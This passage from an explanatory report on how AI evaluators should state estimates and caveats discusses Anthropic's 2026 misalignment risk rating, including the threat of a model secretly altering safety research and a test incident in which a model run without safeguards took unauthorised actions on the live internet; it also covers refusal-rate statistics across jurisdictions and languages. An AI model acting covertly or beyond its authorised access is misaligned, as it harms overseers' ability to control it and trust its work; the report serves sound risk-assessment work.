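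Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 also raises the question of whether an evaluator should change a rating when only the uncertainty has changed. The report covers the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model secretly altering the results of safety research. Anthropic changed its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Anthropic based its assessment on eight claims, many worded with terms like those in the vocabularies. It thought its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had discovered. Of the four arguments for this, taken individually, two supported "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

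Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 30%, and each argument cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. One argument brings the chance down to 12.5%, and four bring it down to about 0.5%. But if all four depend on models being unable to hide their actions, they could fail together. According to thezvi, Anthropic conceded that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong abilities to act covertly.

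According to thezvi's summary of the conclusion, the claims still pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, published in September, attributes this to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of these incidents, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and deliberately run it without its cybersecurity safeguards, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

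Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an evaluator's arguments imply a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. After an unexpected incident, the evaluator still thinks there is a 90% chance that the arguments are right, but a 10% chance that they are wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times the original estimate. The arguments have not changed, but the evaluator trusts them less. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the estimate at 1 in 10,000 and add a safety margin. The word "low" does not show which of these Anthropic did, or how much its estimate rose, if it rose at all.

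Later evidence supports the decision to raise the rating. In its follow-up analysis of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The alignment assessment, one of the four arguments against hidden misalignment, therefore deserved less weight than it had received.

Thezvi also found a problem with how the ratings combine. Another of the eight claims rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk includes that risk, so it was at least "low" even before Anthropic allowed for its uncertainty.

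"Low" had other meanings elsewhere in the same report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, which meant the past risk had been higher than it believed. The Next Web covered the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For automated research, the blog post describes a rating of "low" held with less conviction, partly because the models had outgrown the best tests. So Anthropic expressed its doubt by changing the first rating and by adding a comment beside the second.

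METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from automated research was low but considers it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement may be important, but "plausible" could mean anything from "we can't rule it out" to "about as likely as not".

News coverage simplified the misalignment rating further. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reports rising risk, while Anthropic had described rising uncertainty. Readers who saw only the headline could not know that the company thought its earlier arguments still held.

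### A pattern for the sentence

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by giving four things together: the estimate, its range, the confidence in it and the main reason for doubt. Two sentences are enough, and they keep likelihood and confidence apart as ICD 203 requires:

*We estimate [the event, the setting and the period] at [estimate], with a range of [lowest to highest], which covers [the source of error]. Our confidence in this estimate is [low, moderate or high], mainly because [the reason for doubt].*

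For the hospital's chatbot, the evaluator could write: "We estimate that the chatbot gives 7 harmful answers per 1,000 patient questions, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 11.7, which covers chance variation in our test. We have low confidence in this estimate, mainly because most of the harmful answers were about children's doses, and we do not know how often patients will ask about those."

The pattern also works for a judgement that isn't based on a test. The three specialists who considered whether a child would need hospital treatment could write: "We think it likely (about 70%) that at least one child will need hospital treatment within a year. Our individual estimates ranged from 20% to 90%. Our confidence is low, mainly because nobody has studied what parents do after reading an answer."

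Anthropic could have used a version of it in August: "Our arguments still point to a very low risk. We are less confident in them, mainly because our checks missed serious misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests, so we are taking the precautions we would take for a low risk." If a later investigation restored that confidence, the company could revise only the second sentence.

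## How should caveats be written for readers in several jurisdictions?

An evaluator whose results will be read in several jurisdictions should write one statement of the findings for all of them and add a short note for each. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 400 requests that it should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and the model answers 12. The refusal rate is 97.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 94.8% to 98.3%. The developer may show this result to regulators in Beijing, Brussels, Sacramento and London, who will each read it under a different law.

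### One statement and several notes

The core statement reports what the evaluator did and found, which does not depend on the reader's country. It includes the model version, the requests, the language, the date, the result with its interval, and the main reason for doubt.

An evaluator who writes four separate reports can give four different impressions without writing anything false. The interval seems to meet a minimum of 95% if it is rounded to whole numbers (95% to 98%), but not if it is given to one decimal place. The evaluator could also tell one regulator that the model refused 97% of requests and another that it gave 12 dangerous answers. Both statements are correct, but anyone who compared the reports would wonder why they differ, and a regulator might consider one misleading.

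Readers also need to compare developers. In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which describes evaluations of biological risk as difficult to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. Comparison would be harder still if each developer had several versions of its results.

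Developers can already share one document between jurisdictions. Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code* lets them publish their required transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI relates its Frontier Governance Framework to both California's law and the EU's AI Act.

In each note, the evaluator should state:

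- The legal definition of harm. "Catastrophic" can mean 51 deaths in California and more than a million in a survey of experts.
- The threshold and who set it. Readers may trust a limit less if the developer chose it.
- The version, language and population tested. These repeat the core statement because people may copy the note without it.
- The date of the test and of the law. China's standard, for example, recommends updating the test questions at least once a month.
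- That a test result is not a finding of legal compliance. A regulator or court decides that, usually on more evidence than one test.

The EU note should also name the evaluator and anyone who paid for the test. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

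The notes should contain no new measurements. If a law requires a different calculation, the evaluator should add the result to the core statement, where every reader can see both figures.

### Where the wording has legal force

Some laws regulate the description of an AI system as well as the system itself. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare, in the instructions for use, the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the accuracy users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people.

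Some caveats are therefore compulsory for these systems. If a provider knows that its software misses more tumours on images from old scanners, it must tell hospitals. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They can apply to companies anywhere because, as Cooley explains, the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

Under Article 99, the EU can also fine companies up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover for giving a national authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small businesses, so the maximum is €20 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €200,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €20 million. Under Article 101, developers of general-purpose models that supply such information intentionally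 or negligently face the same maximum fine as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models.

The word "incomplete" matters most for caveats, because a developer can break these rules by leaving out a known weakness even if every sentence it sends is true. The fines apply to information that companies give to authorities, not to advertisements or blog posts. But a developer that answers an authority's request with its published evaluation is responsible for what the evaluation omits.

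California's SB 53 also prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements, including public ones, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer has a better defence if it kept a record of the evidence it relied on. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review.

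A developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, among other reasons. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. There should therefore be a record of any caveat it removes.

It is not yet clear how strictly California will read the word "misleading". In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

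The ban could also make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since silence is unlikely to mislead anyone. This is a reasonable worry about interviews and blog posts, but less of a problem for large developers' transparency reports, which must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A note for US readers may also need to cover Illinois as well as California and New York, because Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

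At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against unsupported claims of accuracy. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado claimed to use a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing.

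The FTC's order bars Workado from claiming that such a product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it, which it must keep. The order binds only Workado, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence are still developing. But the case shows why an evaluator should specify the population tested. Even if the software had been 98% accurate on academic essays, Workado would have needed other evidence to claim the same accuracy on blog posts.

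The UK has no equivalent rules written for AI, although its general ban on misleading commercial practices covers claims that companies make to consumers.

### One result, four notes

For the invented test, the core statement might read:

*On October 5, 2026, we sent version 2.1 of the model 400 requests that it should refuse, once each, in English. It refused 388, or 97.0%, with a 95% interval of 94.8% to 98.3%, which covers chance variation in our choice of requests. It refused all 40 requests about chemical and biological weapons. Two people graded every answer. Our confidence that the result holds in ordinary use is low, mainly because we did not test other languages or attempts to get round the refusals.*

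Each note would begin "Version 2.1, tested in English with 400 requests on October 5, 2026; law checked on December 1, 2026" and end "This is a test result, not a finding of legal compliance." The text in between would differ:

- China: "We used the risk types in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard. Its appendix gives a minimum refusal rate of 95%, for reference only. Our estimate is above the minimum, but the interval includes rates slightly below it. We did not test in Chinese or measure how often the model refuses harmless questions."
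- EU: "The AI Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and sets no minimum refusal rate. The developer chose a target of 96%. Our estimate is above the target, but the interval extends below it. The developer paid for this test."
- California: "State law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It sets no minimum refusal rate. We did not estimate the probability of such an incident. The model could still answer up to about 7% of requests about chemical and biological weapons."
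- UK: "No UK law defines harm from general-purpose models or sets a minimum refusal rate, so we used our own published definition. We did not test whether any particular use of the model complies with other laws, such as those on data protection."

The Chinese note needs the most careful wording. The model passes this part of the test under the standard's method, because its 97.0% refusal rate is above the 95% minimum. If the true refusal rate were exactly 95%, the model would answer 12 or fewer of the 400 requests only about 4% of the time. The evidence therefore favours a true rate above the minimum, so writing only that the model "may fail" would make it sound worse than it probably is.

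With 11 dangerous answers instead of 12, the lower end of the interval would have been 95.1%. The conclusion also depends on the type of interval. A one-sided 95% limit, the kind used in the rule of three, would be just above 95% for the same 12 answers. As with the CV-sorting tool, the evaluator should choose the method before the test and use it for every jurisdiction.

Even certainty that the refusal rate is above 95% would not establish compliance with the Chinese standard. The appendix from the Standardization Administration of China lists the refusal rates as one of five expected results for a model's output. An assessor should also check, for example, that the developer labels generated images correctly, and should judge the output compliant only if it meets all five.

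The 7% in the California note comes from applying the usual calculation for a test with no failures to 40 requests. This evidence would not support a company's claim that "the model refuses all requests about biological weapons". It would give even less support to the conclusion that the catastrophic risk is negligible, because a refusal rate does not measure the probability of harm.

### The same test in ten languages

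The words "in English" in the core statement could matter more than the interval. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards.

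On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. If the invented model refused dangerous requests 10 percentage points less often in Japanese than in English, its refusal rate in Japanese would be 87%, far below the Chinese minimum and far outside the interval for English.

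English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's share of acceptable answers was about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the other model's was about 14% lower. Part of this gap is probably luck, because the comparison picks the best of several languages, with at most 148 privacy prompts in each. Still, the gap is a good reason not to describe an English result as an upper limit for other languages.

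The researchers also found that an AI grader's agreement with human graders varied by language. Their labels differed for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. At the Japanese rate, they would disagree on about 76 of 400 answers, while the result of the invented test depends on only 12. An evaluator who uses an AI grader should therefore state how well it agreed with human graders in the language tested.

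A refusal can look different in another language. The researchers found that models often avoided a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes suggested lawful alternatives without openly refusing. A grader that looked only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count such answers as failures, so the evaluator has to define what counts as a refusal in the core statement.

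The network tried to improve its grading in a later test of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). It used two AI graders instead of one and had human graders record more about the quality of the output. It also translated the graders' instructions into each task's language to see whether this changed the graders' reasoning.

Local law can change what counts as a failure. In the first test, Canadian researchers wrote the Cantonese prompts for readers from Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. One prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was invalid because the poem's copyright in Canada expired on January 1, 2016. In the UK, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

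Suppose two of the 12 answers in the invented test helped someone reprint this poem. For Canadian readers, an evaluator might drop both requests, which leaves 388 refusals out of 398, or 97.5%. The interval would then run from 95.4% to 98.6%, entirely above the Chinese minimum of 95%, so removing two requests for a good legal reason would change the conclusion about that minimum. The evaluator should keep 388 out of 400 as the main result, report the second count beside it in the core statement, and explain the rule that separates them. The Canadian note can refer readers to the second count.

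### Will anyone read the caveats?

The main objection to this advice is that readers skip standard warnings. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Regulators have more reason than software shoppers to read carefully, but journalists and customers may not.

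Legal duties can make important caveats harder to find. If a company can be fined for incomplete information, its lawyers have a reason to add every caveat they can think of, including many that matter little to readers.

A warning can also make a bad answer look safe. In the multilingual test, the most common reason the AI grader and people disagreed was that a model began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. For example, a user asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted the answer partly because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the details still seemed to encourage the test. Readers could make the same mistake if a report follows a confident headline with "results may not generalise".

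A caveat is boilerplate if an evaluator could paste it into any report. "We tested only in English, and two other models were up to about 15% less safe in other languages" is more useful because readers can see what might be wrong and by how much. Caveats that wouldn't change a reader's decision belong in an appendix.

The remaining caveats should appear in order of how much they could change the result, starting with the largest. In the invented test, chance could move the refusal rate by about 2 percentage points, while a change of language might move it by 10 or more. The caveat about language should therefore come first, even though the interval is easier to calculate and looks more scientific.

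Short notes carry a risk because a caveat that seems minor to the evaluator may matter to a regulator. The full list of caveats should remain available, and a developer should send it when answering an official request. But even a long list does not make up for missing evidence. Under the FTC's order, for example, Workado could not use a warning that accuracy may vary in place of the evidence it lacked.

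Evaluators can also test the notes before publishing them. They could give the Chinese note to ten people who did not work on the evaluation and ask whether the model's refusal rate in Chinese is above 95%. The correct answer is that nobody knows, because the evaluators tested only in English. If several people answer "yes", the evaluators should move the sentence about language to the beginning and try again with ten new readers.
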